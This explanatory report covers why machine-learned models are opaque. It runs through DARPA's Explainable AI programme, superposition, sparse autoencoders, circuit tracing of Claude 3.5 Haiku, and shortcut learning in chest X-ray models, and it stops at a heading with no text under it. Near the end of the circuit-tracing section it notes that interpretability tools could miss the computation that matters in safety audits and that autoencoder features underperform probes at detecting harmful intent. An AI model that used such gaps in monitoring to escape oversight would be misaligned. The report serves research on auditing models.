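# Opaque machine-learned models: why they are hard to share, audit and diagnose, and what DARPA's Explainable AI programme did about it

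## What a learned model is, and the problem DARPA saw in it

A learned model is a function from inputs to outputs whose internal numbers come from training on data rather than from a programmer. Spam filters, face recognition systems and chatbots all contain learned models. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that even people with access to the model, including those who built it, cannot tell why it produces its outputs. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that tries to explain those outputs. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Department of Defense, announced a programme under that name in August 2016 and ran it from 2017 to 2021.

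Opaque models are hard to diagnose, audit and share. Diagnosing a model means finding out why it failed, so that someone can foresee or repair the next failure. In an audit, someone other than the developer checks the model against stated requirements. Sharing a model means that its builder passes it to another party to use or build on. DARPA wrote a good deal about diagnosis, came to auditing late, and never made sharing an aim.

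### Models, parameters and training

A model might receive a photograph and output a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the photograph shows a cat. A computer represents a grey photograph of 100 by 100 pixels as a list of 10,000 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The model combines those numbers with its own numbers, called parameters. In symbols, the output is *p* = *f*(*x*; *θ*), where *x* is the photograph, *θ* is the full list of parameters, which are set during training, and *f* is the method the developer chose for combining *x* and *θ*.

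To train the model, the developer collects photographs that people have labelled "cat" or "not cat", fills *θ* with random values and runs the photographs through the model. A formula called the loss measures how far the outputs are from the labels. The training program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this step many thousands of times, and nobody ever writes down what a cat looks like.

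Before training starts, the developer also sets some labelled photographs aside. The model's held-out accuracy is the share of these it labels correctly, so 930 correct answers out of 1,000 is 93 per cent. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its training photographs. But the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, and the accuracy is a single average, so it doesn't show which photographs the model will get wrong.

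In most current systems *f* is a neural network, a stack of layers made up of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a parameter, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. If the first layer of the cat model has 100 units and each unit reads all 10,000 pixels, that layer alone has a million parameters. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers. David Gunning, who managed the DARPA programme until 2019, gave the usual description of what the layers do in a progress briefing, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017). In his description, units in the first layer respond to simple shapes, those in the second to more complex structures, and those in the last to abstract concepts. This description is rough, and it doesn't give a meaning for any single one of the million parameters.

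Now suppose the camera sits on a simulated drone that has to find a lost cat. Nobody can label the right move for every possible view. A reinforcement-learning agent is a learned model that chooses actions, and it learns from rewards instead of labels. The training program awards a point when the drone hovers over the cat and deducts one when it crashes, then adjusts the parameters to make moves that led to high scores more likely. Engineers call the resulting rule for choosing actions a policy. A left turn may make sense only because of what it allows twenty moves later, so the drone's behaviour is harder to explain than a label on a photograph.

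### Programs that could print their reasoning

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA*, Gunning divided the history of AI into waves. In the first wave, engineers wrote logic rules for narrow domains, and the systems could not learn. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on infections, belongs to this wave, and Gunning listed it among DARPA's contributions to AI. In the second wave, engineers built statistical models and trained them on large amounts of data.

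MYCIN's knowledge consisted of rules that its builders had gathered from medical experts. Under Rule 9, for example, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program turned such rules into explanations. The programmers composed every rule from a library of 60 building blocks, each with a template for its English translation, so the program could print any rule in readable form. During a consultation, it also stored a "history tree" that recorded each goal, the rules it had tried for that goal, whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, why it had failed.

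In one sample session, the program's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, the program prints the rule it is working on, with three facts it has already established about the organism and the conclusion that would follow if the infection came from elsewhere. The physician can then type HOW to see where any of those facts came from. For one of them, the program shows the rule that established it. For the gram stain, it shows that the physician supplied the fact in answer to question 11. Because the tree also recorded failures, the program could also explain why it had not reached a particular conclusion.

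Such a trace showed, in English, the actual rules that had produced the answer, but even this full access to the program's steps was not enough to explain it. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that rules like MYCIN's compress an underlying model of disease, and that only this deeper knowledge can justify them. A physician could see that Rule 9 had applied without seeing why anyone should believe it. Keith Darlington also reports many shortcomings in MYCIN's explanations. Gunning accepted the general criticism in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, which he wrote with David Aha of the Naval Research Laboratory, the programme's independent evaluator. They wrote that systems of this kind "fell short of user needs for comprehension", because a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation.

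A neural network can also print a trace. For the first layer of the cat model, the trace would be an accurate list of a million multiplications, but it would contain no statements about cats.

### DARPA's account of how the problem arose

The call for proposals that opened the programme, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), attributes the problem "to some extent" to AI's success. Rule-based systems could explain themselves from a record of their inference steps, but they cost too much to build and couldn't handle the complexity of the real world. Gunning blamed the way the rules were written, saying in AFCEA's *AI, Please Explain Yourself* that people "could never quite specify knowledge in the right way". Machine-learning techniques that build models of the world "in their own internal representations" worked better, but their models were less explainable. DARPA's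 list of these techniques includes older statistical methods, such as support vector machines and random forests, as well as reinforcement learning and deep neural networks.

Fred Kennedy, who directed another DARPA office, put it more bluntly at a naval conference. He said that "we have no idea" why the algorithms can tell a cat from a baboon, and that the features they pick out have very little to do with how humans identify things (Knapp, *DARPA official*).

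This history fits deep networks better than it fits machine learning as a whole. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of branching questions, is also a learned model, but a person can follow a small one from top to bottom. DARPA placed decision trees at the explainable end of its range. Its broader thesis, stated in the 2016 call, was that there is "an inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Gunning's chart illustrating this tension marks the explainability scale as "notional", so it reflects a judgement about the methods rather than measurements. Three years later, Gunning and Aha wrote only that there "seems to be" such a tension.

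### The six questions

On 11 August 2016, the day after DARPA posted the call, Gunning presented the programme to prospective bidders. The central diagram in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) shows training data entering a machine-learning process, which produces a "learned function". This function gives a decision or recommendation to a user with a task to perform. Six questions addressed to the system appear beside the user. The right-hand column below applies them to the cat model.

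| The user's question | Applied to the cat model |
|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | What in this photograph led to the answer "cat"? |
| Why not something else? | What would have had to differ for the answer to be "not cat"? |
| When do you succeed? | On which kinds of photograph is the model reliable? |
| When do you fail? | Does it go wrong at night, or with kittens, or with foxes? |
| When can I trust you? | Can the user act on this answer without looking at the photograph? |
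| How do I correct an error? | After a wrong answer, what should someone change? |

In the 2017 version of the diagram, the current system shows the user only "This is a cat (p = .93)". This is the model's output for one photograph, and it answers none of the six questions. Held-out accuracy is slightly more useful because it measures how often the model succeeds, though not when. Gunning's sketch of a future system adds that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws, and shows the part of the image that contains the telling feature. That addresses the first question, but the diagram leaves out the possibility that the model based its output on something else in the picture, even if the animal does have whiskers.

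The last question, how to correct an error, gets the weakest answer. In the diagram of the future, the user who once asked it now says, "I know why you erred", which doesn't mean the user knows how to correct the error. In its call, DARPA said only that it would "perhaps" be possible to convey how to correct the system's mistakes, and conceded that most machine-learning techniques of the time could not do this. Gunning lists correctability as "extra credit" among the things to measure.

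### The analyst and the test operator

These questions come from end users, who depend on a system's output but did not build the system. DARPA wanted them to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Appropriate trust means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong, so an explanation that only raised users' confidence would not achieve this. The 2016 call describes two typical users.

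One is an intelligence analyst. An algorithm sifts masses of video and other data and recommends items, such as a clip of two trucks at a loading site. The analyst decides which items to pursue and which to report as evidence. According to DARPA, the analyst has to filter out the algorithm's false alarms and detect drift, a growing mismatch between a model and the data it processes. The analyst must also judge whether each item supports or contradicts the hypothesis under study. Gunning met government analysts early in the programme and recalled one of them in TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019). She had to put her name to any recommendation she passed on, and she, rather than the algorithm, would be blamed if it proved mistaken.

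The other is the test operator of a new autonomous system, who has to decide how and when to use it on future missions. The model is typically a reinforcement-learning agent like the cat-seeking drone. DARPA argued that conditions in the field often differ from the original design specifications, and that commanders will use a system in ways its designers never planned. A good score under the design conditions is then a poor guide, and the operator needs to understand something of how the system makes its choices. Gunning imagined a debriefing after each mission, in which the operator would learn why the vehicle had turned around or failed.

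The analyst's case had stronger evidence because the complaint came from people already working with such tools. The operator's case was still a forecast in 2019, when Gunning told TechTalks that autonomous systems trained through deep learning were "not quite out on the field yet".

### Which obstacles DARPA's documents address

False alarms, drift and the correction of errors are all matters of diagnosis, and the 2016 call covers all three from the user's point of view. The analyst needs to notice that a recommendation is bad, but is not expected to find the fault in the training data and retrain the model. DARPA chose this focus deliberately. Gunning told TechTalks that the programme had settled early on the lay user, and that he was glad it had not concentrated on developers, because other people were already building tools for them.

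Later accounts included more kinds of user. *XAI* (Gunning, Stefik and colleagues, 2019) still starts from the end user, but adds developers and test operators who look for areas to improve, and policymakers who want to assess whether a system is fair. By 2021 the programme's own presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)* by Gunning's successor Matt Turek, listed three groups. Developers use explanations to debug and refine a system, end users to make and justify decisions, and policymakers and regulators to check that decisions are defensible and meet legal or policy requirements. A timeline on the same slide includes acceptance testing and regulatory reviews.

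DARPA's account now included audit, but only as a need. Listing regulators among the people who want explanations does not show that an explanation would let them determine whether a system complies. The 2017 briefing uses the phrase "audit trail" for something unrelated, a drawing of the most strongly activated path through a network for one output.

DARPA's programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gives two aims: to produce more explainable models that still predict well, and to enable people to understand, trust and manage the systems built on them. Sharing models is not a stated aim. In the 2016 call, DARPA does ask for open-source software and an architecture whose components others can swap in and out. These requests concern the code the programme would produce and don't address whether someone who receives a trained model can judge what it will do.

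At the conference where Kennedy spoke about cats and baboons, Frank Kelley, the Navy's deputy assistant secretary for unmanned systems, described operating a machine that others have built. According to Knapp's account, Kelley compared it to "throwing a master switch on" and praying that the Naval Research Laboratory and Johns Hopkins had known what they were doing. An operator in that position has the whole system but can rely only on its makers' reputation. Kennedy answered that the system has to tell its users what it is thinking. He did not address what the laboratories should hand over with the machine, such as its training data or a list of its known failures.

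## Why the contents of a learned model are hard to read

Even if the laboratories had given Kelley everything they had, including the code, the training data and the value of every parameter, the Navy's best machine-learning engineers would probably still have struggled to explain why the machine had turned left.

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine "thinks"* (2016) separates three reasons why people cannot understand how an algorithm works. Its owner may keep it secret, the person looking may lack the technical training to read it, or the computation may run in so many dimensions at once that it doesn't match the way people reason. A court order can end the secrecy and an expert can supply the training, but the mismatch with human reasoning makes a model opaque even to experts with full access.

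Opacity also depends on the person trying to understand the system. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the things the person could cite to explain an output. In one of his examples, a system that scores loan applicants for risk, a bank teller needs to know what goes in the income field and which output is the risk score, while an engineer who maintains the system needs to know about the variables in between. Zednik notes that engineers are often the first to ask for an explanation, even though they usually have the parameter values. The values don't satisfy them because deep networks often represent abstract properties of their data in ways that don't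 map neatly onto single parameters.

Philosophers also distinguish between not knowing how a model computes and not knowing what it has learnt. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) restates Boge's earlier argument that these are different problems, and a researcher can solve one without solving the other. Particle physicists, for instance, used networks to pick out traces of a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions, then removed the information about one physical quantity at a time from the data. In one version of the problem, a network without the mass information could no longer tell the traces from ordinary collisions, so the physicists learnt what the network relied on without examining its parameters. Conversely, someone could check every multiplication in the cat model without realising that a certain sum measures whiskers.

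Schuster and Boge name two main sources of opacity in deep networks, their size and the fact that their parameters have no content of their own. A physicist writing a formula for a swinging spring includes a symbol to stand for friction. But nobody gives a network's parameters a meaning before training, and training only requires that they produce good outputs.

### A rent formula in one layer and in two

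Missing content causes trouble long before size does. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, illustrate this with apartment rents. They took part in the DARPA programme, building explanations for game-playing agents. Their first formula predicts the rent *y* from the area *x*₁ and the number of bedrooms *x*₂:

*y* = 2.1*x*₁ + 0.6*x*₂ + 500

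Every number here has a meaning. If the area is in square feet and the rent in dollars, each extra square foot adds $2.10, each bedroom adds 60 cents, and the baseline is $500. A 600-square-foot, two-bedroom apartment rents for $1,761.20.

The second formula first computes two intermediate quantities, or latent features, and then combines them:

*z*₁ = 0.4*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂ − 232

*z*₂ = 1.4*x*₁ + 2.8*x*₂ − 500

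*y*′ = 0.2*z*₁ − 0.4*z*₂ − 125

Druce and colleagues observe that patterns are now much harder to see from a few sample outputs. The formulas themselves are no easier to read. Both *z*₁ and *z*₂ rise with area, and nothing in the three lines looks absurd. But substituting the first two lines into the third gives

*y*′ = −0.48*x*₁ − 0.96*x*₂ + 28.6

This is a different rule from the first formula, and a bad one. Under it, rent falls by 48 cents with each extra square foot, and the 600-square-foot apartment costs minus $261.32. Few readers would notice this from the layered version, although checking it takes only a minute of school algebra.

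The algebra works because every step is linear, so that two layers collapse into one. Real networks prevent this collapse by applying a fixed nonlinear function between layers. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Applying it to *z*₁ and *z*₂ before the last step splits the rent formula into three rules:

| Value of *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ | Latent features above zero | Predicted rent |
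|---|---|---|
| Below about 357 | Neither | −125 |
| From about 357 to 580 | *z*₂ only | −0.56*x*₁ − 1.12*x*₂ + 75 |
| Above 580 | *z*₁ and *z*₂ | −0.48*x*₁ − 0.96*x*₂ + 28.6 |

The model now predicts the same rent for all small apartments. An extra square foot lowers the predicted rent by 56 cents above the first switching point and by 48 cents above the second. The switching points, 357 and 580, do not appear in the formulas, so the reader has to work out where each latent feature crosses zero to find them. The latent features also have no obvious names, because both depend on *x*₁ + 2*x*₂, the area plus two square feet for each bedroom, a quantity no tenant or landlord uses.

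This example is unusually simple because both latent features weigh area and bedrooms in the same proportion. If the proportions differed, the two switching lines could cross and create four rules instead of three. With 100 latent features and the same two inputs, there could be up to 5,051 rules. The cat model has 10,000 inputs, and the 100 units in its first layer could divide the possible photographs into 2¹⁰⁰ regions, or about 10³⁰.

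For any one photograph, a network built from ReLU units reduces to a single linear formula for its score, which an engineer with full access can calculate exactly. But the formula has a coefficient for each of the 10,000 pixels, may no longer apply if the photograph changes slightly, and uses the brightness of individual pixels rather than features such as ears or fur.

Druce and colleagues note that a deep network may have thousands or even millions of latent features. Size alone would make such a network unreadable. A decision tree with a million branches consists entirely of plain if-then statements, yet nobody could hold them all in mind. Large language models, which generate text, have billions of parameters. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post about its Claude models, the AI company Anthropic writes that there are also billions of computations behind each word,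 and that the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

### More features than neurons

Looking at a network's units, which researchers often call neurons, instead of its parameters doesn't fully solve the problem, because some neurons are active for several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a language-model neuron that is active for city names in one context and for dates or pieces of program code in another. If each neuron were active for only one thing, such as whiskers or fur, a list of active neurons would serve as a rough explanation. Some neurons in image models do behave this way.

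Neuroscientists met a similar problem. The "grandmother cell", a neuron active only when someone thinks of their grandmother, began as a joke. Researchers later found a neuron that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses this story to introduce distributed representation, in which a pattern across many neurons stands for a concept and each neuron takes part in many patterns.

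The leading account of why networks do this comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is roughly a property of the input, such as the presence of a snout, and each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of neuron activity, meaning a particular mixture of neurons. Other researchers had already suggested a similar idea, and Elhage and colleagues set out to demonstrate it.

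Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example with colours. Suppose a network has only two neurons to represent red, green and blue. It can assign red the point (1, 0), green the point (−1/2, √3/2) and blue the point (−1/2, −√3/2), which form an equilateral triangle. It represents a mixture by adding the points in proportion to the amount of each colour. Neither neuron represents a single colour. The first, for example, has the value −1/2 for both pure green and pure blue.

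To recover the colours, a reader who knows the three directions can measure how far the activity points along each one and set negative scores to zero. In symbols, the recovered colours are

*x̂* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Here *x* lists the amounts of red, green and blue, and the columns of *W* are the three directions. *Wx* is the neuron activity, multiplying by *W*ᵀ compares that activity with each direction, and *b* is a small adjustment, which can be zero here. Pure red scores 1 for red and −1/2 for each of the others, so only red remains. Red and green together score 1/2 each, and blue, which scores −1, is removed. But when all three colours are fully present, their points cancel to (0, 0), so white looks the same as black. A dark red with one third of full red also lands on the same point as a salmon pink made from full red and two thirds each of green and blue. The scheme works only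 if no more than two colours occur at once.

Features that are rarely active can be packed together with little interference, because they are seldom active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues tested this on small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions, with some features weighted more heavily than others in the loss. When all the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers also showed that a network can carry out simple computations, such as taking absolute values, on features packed in this way.

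Larger networks have far more room for this. A space of *d* dimensions has only *d* directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *d*. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) concludes that a polysemantic network may be a compressed version of a much larger one in which every neuron stands for a single concept. Elhage and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis and wrote that it was "very unclear" what to generalise from their toy models to real networks.

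### Sparse autoencoders

If a network compresses a larger one, then perhaps researchers can unpack it. Their main tool for doing so has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activity of the first. For each input, it receives the list *h* of neuron activities at one layer and converts it into a much longer list *f*, in which nearly all the entries should be zero. It then tries to rebuild *h* from *f*. In a common version, training minimises

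‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding. The second penalises active features, and the researcher chooses the constant λ to set the balance between the two. Each entry of *f* is a candidate feature. To find out what it stands for, a person or another model looks through the texts that activate it most strongly and gives it a label. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point to work that used this method to break down the activity of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, into concepts that people could interpret.

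The labels are approximate. When Anthropic's researchers examined a question about the capital of Texas, one of the features they had grouped under "Texas" was active for text about the state's law and government. The label "Texas" fits the feature's role in that question but leaves out the law and government. Autoencoders are also trained to favour short lists of features, so a short list isn't independent evidence that the network itself works with only a few features at a time.

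### Tracing a single answer

A sparse autoencoder lists the features present at one layer but doesn't show how they produce other features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, presents a method for following those steps in transformers, the usual design for language models. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Its attention layers move information from one token's position to another, and its layers of ordinary neurons process the information at each position.

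1. The researchers train a "cross-layer transcoder", a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the neuron layers. Each of its features reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.
2. They pick a prompt and run the model on it. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real neurons, they add the difference back as an "error node", which has no interpretation. They also freeze the attention pattern, meaning the record of which positions passed information to which.
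3. They draw an attribution graph, which links the prompt, the active features and the output. The weight of the link from feature *s* to feature *t* is *a*ₛ*w*ₛₜ, where *a*ₛ is the activity of *s* and *w*ₛₜ is the strength of the connection. Because the attention pattern is frozen, the total input to a feature is simply the sum of its incoming links.
4. They prune the graph, since even a short prompt can produce millions of links. The default settings remove about nine nodes in ten and reduce the share of behaviour explained by about 20 per cent.
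5. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
6. They intervene on the original model, for instance by suppressing a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have memorised the sentence or first identified the state as Texas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". It also showed direct links from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

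The interventions supported the two-step reading. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model then output the capitals of other states. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". These results are much stronger evidence than a plausible label, because they tested a prediction about the original model's output that could have failed.

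Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen list several later, independent implementations of the method, including one by the research group EleutherAI and an open library that covers Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Outside researchers can therefore apply it to models with public parameters.

### How much of a model these methods account for

No single percentage shows how closely a replacement model matches the original, because the available figures measure different things. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes the full replacement model, in which the transcoder's reconstructions stand in for all the neuron layers, from the local version, which adds the reconstruction errors back. Ameisen and colleagues ran a full replacement of a small 18-layer model, using 10 million features. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test left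 out prompts that the original got wrong and those it answered with more than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure excludes the easiest cases. The local version always matches the original's output on the prompt it was built for, but only because the error nodes supply what the reconstructions miss.

The errors are larger for the bigger model. For the 18-layer model, the transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent, with an average of 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7 per cent even with 30 million features, with 235 active per token.

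Making a graph readable loses more information. Ameisen and colleagues calculate a completeness score, which measures how much of the input to a graph's important nodes comes from features rather than from errors or pruned parts. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87. The default pruning left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and a graph of 27 nodes, which a person could take in fairly quickly, scored 0.58. Schuster and Boge describe this trade-off in general terms. The most faithful explanation of a model is a complete description of it, but nobody can follow that description.

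Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and they said even these captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The method freezes the attention pattern, so its graphs show what information moved between positions but systematically leave out why it moved. When the 18-layer model completed the acronym for the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" after an initial N, the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its main effect ran through attention, where their method could not detect it.

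A graph can also show steps that differ from the model's own. For an analogy that paired Zagreb with Croatia and then gave Copenhagen, a version of the method with a separate transcoder for each layer found a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features in the first layer. The simpler graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the model's steps if the original model really does build up its answer over many layers. The sparsity penalty encourages this simplification because a single feature that writes to many layers incurs a smaller penalty than a chain of features.

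Ameisen and colleagues checked for such differences by making the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical directions would score 1). The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, and the size of the effects could become badly wrong. Larger transcoders did not fix this and in some respects made it worse. The individual links in the attribution graph were more accurate. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. An attribution graph is therefore a good source of hypotheses about particular steps, but each hypothesis still needs to be tested with its own intervention. Lindsey and colleagues gave a similar warning about safety audits, where they saw a significant likelihood that the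 method would miss the computation that mattered.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that had not appeared in training, and reported negative results in March 2025. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on a model's neuron activity, did this almost perfectly. Classifiers that used a small number of autoencoder features did worse, most clearly on the unfamiliar prompts, and the team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The result counts heavily against using the features to detect something already known, but less against using them for discovery, because a probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect. Lindsey and colleagues defend their own approach on this ground, arguing that simpler tools can test a hypothesis about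 a model but that coming up with the right hypothesis is often harder.

In 2026 Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved limits on how many active features a reader can identify, even under good conditions. With *d* neurons and *n* suitably spread features, a reader can almost always tell which features are active if they switch on at random and their expected number is at most of the order of *d*/log *n*. A guarantee for every possible combination holds only up to the order of √*d*. For 10,000 neurons and a million features, ignoring constant factors, the limits are several hundred active features in the typical case and about 100 in the worst case.

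These theorems assume that each feature is either on or off and that the reader already knows its direction. In a trained network the directions are unknown, so a sparse autoencoder has to estimate them from the network's activity. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite recent findings that some interpretable features have a more complicated shape than a single direction, although they think sparse methods can still capture part of that structure.

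## How a model can predict well for the wrong reason

Since nobody can read most of what a network has learnt, developers usually judge it by its outputs, above all its accuracy on held-out data. But a high score doesn't show what the model relies on. It may rely on a shortcut, which is a feature that goes with the right answer in the available data but not in general. If most of the cat photographs in a collection showed cats indoors, the cat model could score well by detecting sofas, even on the test photographs, because they come from the same collection.

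### Two hospitals and a mark in the corner

Suppose a developer trains a model to detect a lung disease on scans from two hospitals, then tests it on 1,000 held-out scans from the same hospitals. Of the test scans, 500 come from Hospital A, where 80 per cent of patients are ill, and 500 come from Hospital B, where 10 per cent are. Each hospital's scanner prints its own mark in the corner of the image.

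A model that reads only the mark can classify every patient at A as ill and every patient at B as healthy. It correctly classifies 400 patients at A and 450 at B, or 85 per cent overall. A model that examines the lungs and correctly classifies 85 per cent of the ill patients and 85 per cent of the healthy ones gets the same score.

A model that uses both the mark and the lungs does even better. It bases its predictions on the lungs at A but classifies everyone at B as healthy. It makes fewer mistakes this way because using the lungs at B would flag about 110 patients, of whom only about 43 are ill.

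| What the model uses | Correct at A | Correct at B | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark only | 400 of 500 | 450 of 500 | 85% |
| Lungs only | 425 of 500 | 425 of 500 | 85% |
| Mark and lungs | 425 of 500 | 450 of 500 | 87.5% |

Training favours whatever improves the score, so it pushes towards the combined model, even though that model misses all 50 ill patients at B.

If a third hospital, whose scanner prints neither mark, used the mark-reading model, every patient there would get the same answer, so the model could not help identify who is ill. Its accuracy might still look respectable, because if it labelled everyone healthy and 10 per cent were ill, it would be right 90 per cent of the time.

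Medical studies often report a different measure, the AUC (area under the curve), which avoids this problem. It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The mark-reading model has an AUC of 0.5 within either hospital but about 0.85 on the pooled scans, because most of the ill patients are at A.

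The developer could expose the shortcut with an intervention, changing one thing while holding the rest fixed, but would first have to suspect the mark. Pasting A's mark over B's on a scan would flip the answer of the model that relies on the mark from healthy to ill, while the answer of the model that relies on the lungs would not change.

### Chest X-rays from real hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied almost the same situation with 158,323 real chest X-rays. Pneumonia was present in 34.2 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 per cent of those from a hospital network in Indiana. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from both. Ranking those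 images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

The network's AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.815 on the Indiana images. Training on pooled data had not made the network worse in Indiana, where networks trained on a single source scored 0.756 and 0.725. But anyone who relied on the figure of 0.931 would have expected too much of the network. The Indiana results are uncertain because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

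Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. The images therefore contain enough information to identify the hospital, but this doesn't show that the pneumonia network used it. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes the same distinction between a cue that a model encodes and one it relies on.

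To test for reliance, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. Five per cent of patients in every set had pneumonia, and only the split of cases between the sources varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on held-out images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
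| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more closely a patient's hospital was correlated with the diagnosis, the better the network did on held-out data and the worse it did in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut, because the researchers created the correlation themselves.

Using data from a single hospital would not necessarily help. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatient images from emergency department images without error, and the inpatients had more pneumonia. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

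The COVID-19 pandemic led to an extreme version of the problem. Many developers took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) rebuilt a typical system to examine the shortcuts that such systems learn. They used 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The system's AUC was 0.992 on held-out images but only 0.76 on images from Spain, so it lost about half of its advantage over chance. When they trained on the Spanish images instead, where positive and negative images came from the same region, the AUC fell from 0.995 on held-out images to 0.70 on the first dataset.

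Simpler models showed the same gap. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so differences in how the sources defined a case did not explain it. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence the output, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted image edges and the letters marking the left or right side of the body.

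DeGrave and colleagues then tested these clues by editing images. They swapped the side markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. In the negative image, the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half. Swapping random patches of the same size usually changed the estimate much less. In the positive image, the estimate fell but stayed near 99 per cent, so the marker was not the only feature that mattered. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the estimate.

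Testing at a new hospital exposes only the shortcuts that stop working there. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patients' positions carried over between their datasets, so even part of the 0.76 may have come from shortcuts. Zech and colleagues describe a shortcut that could work at almost any hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse itself. A model that detects tubes could score well but miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

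### The model that rated asthma as protective

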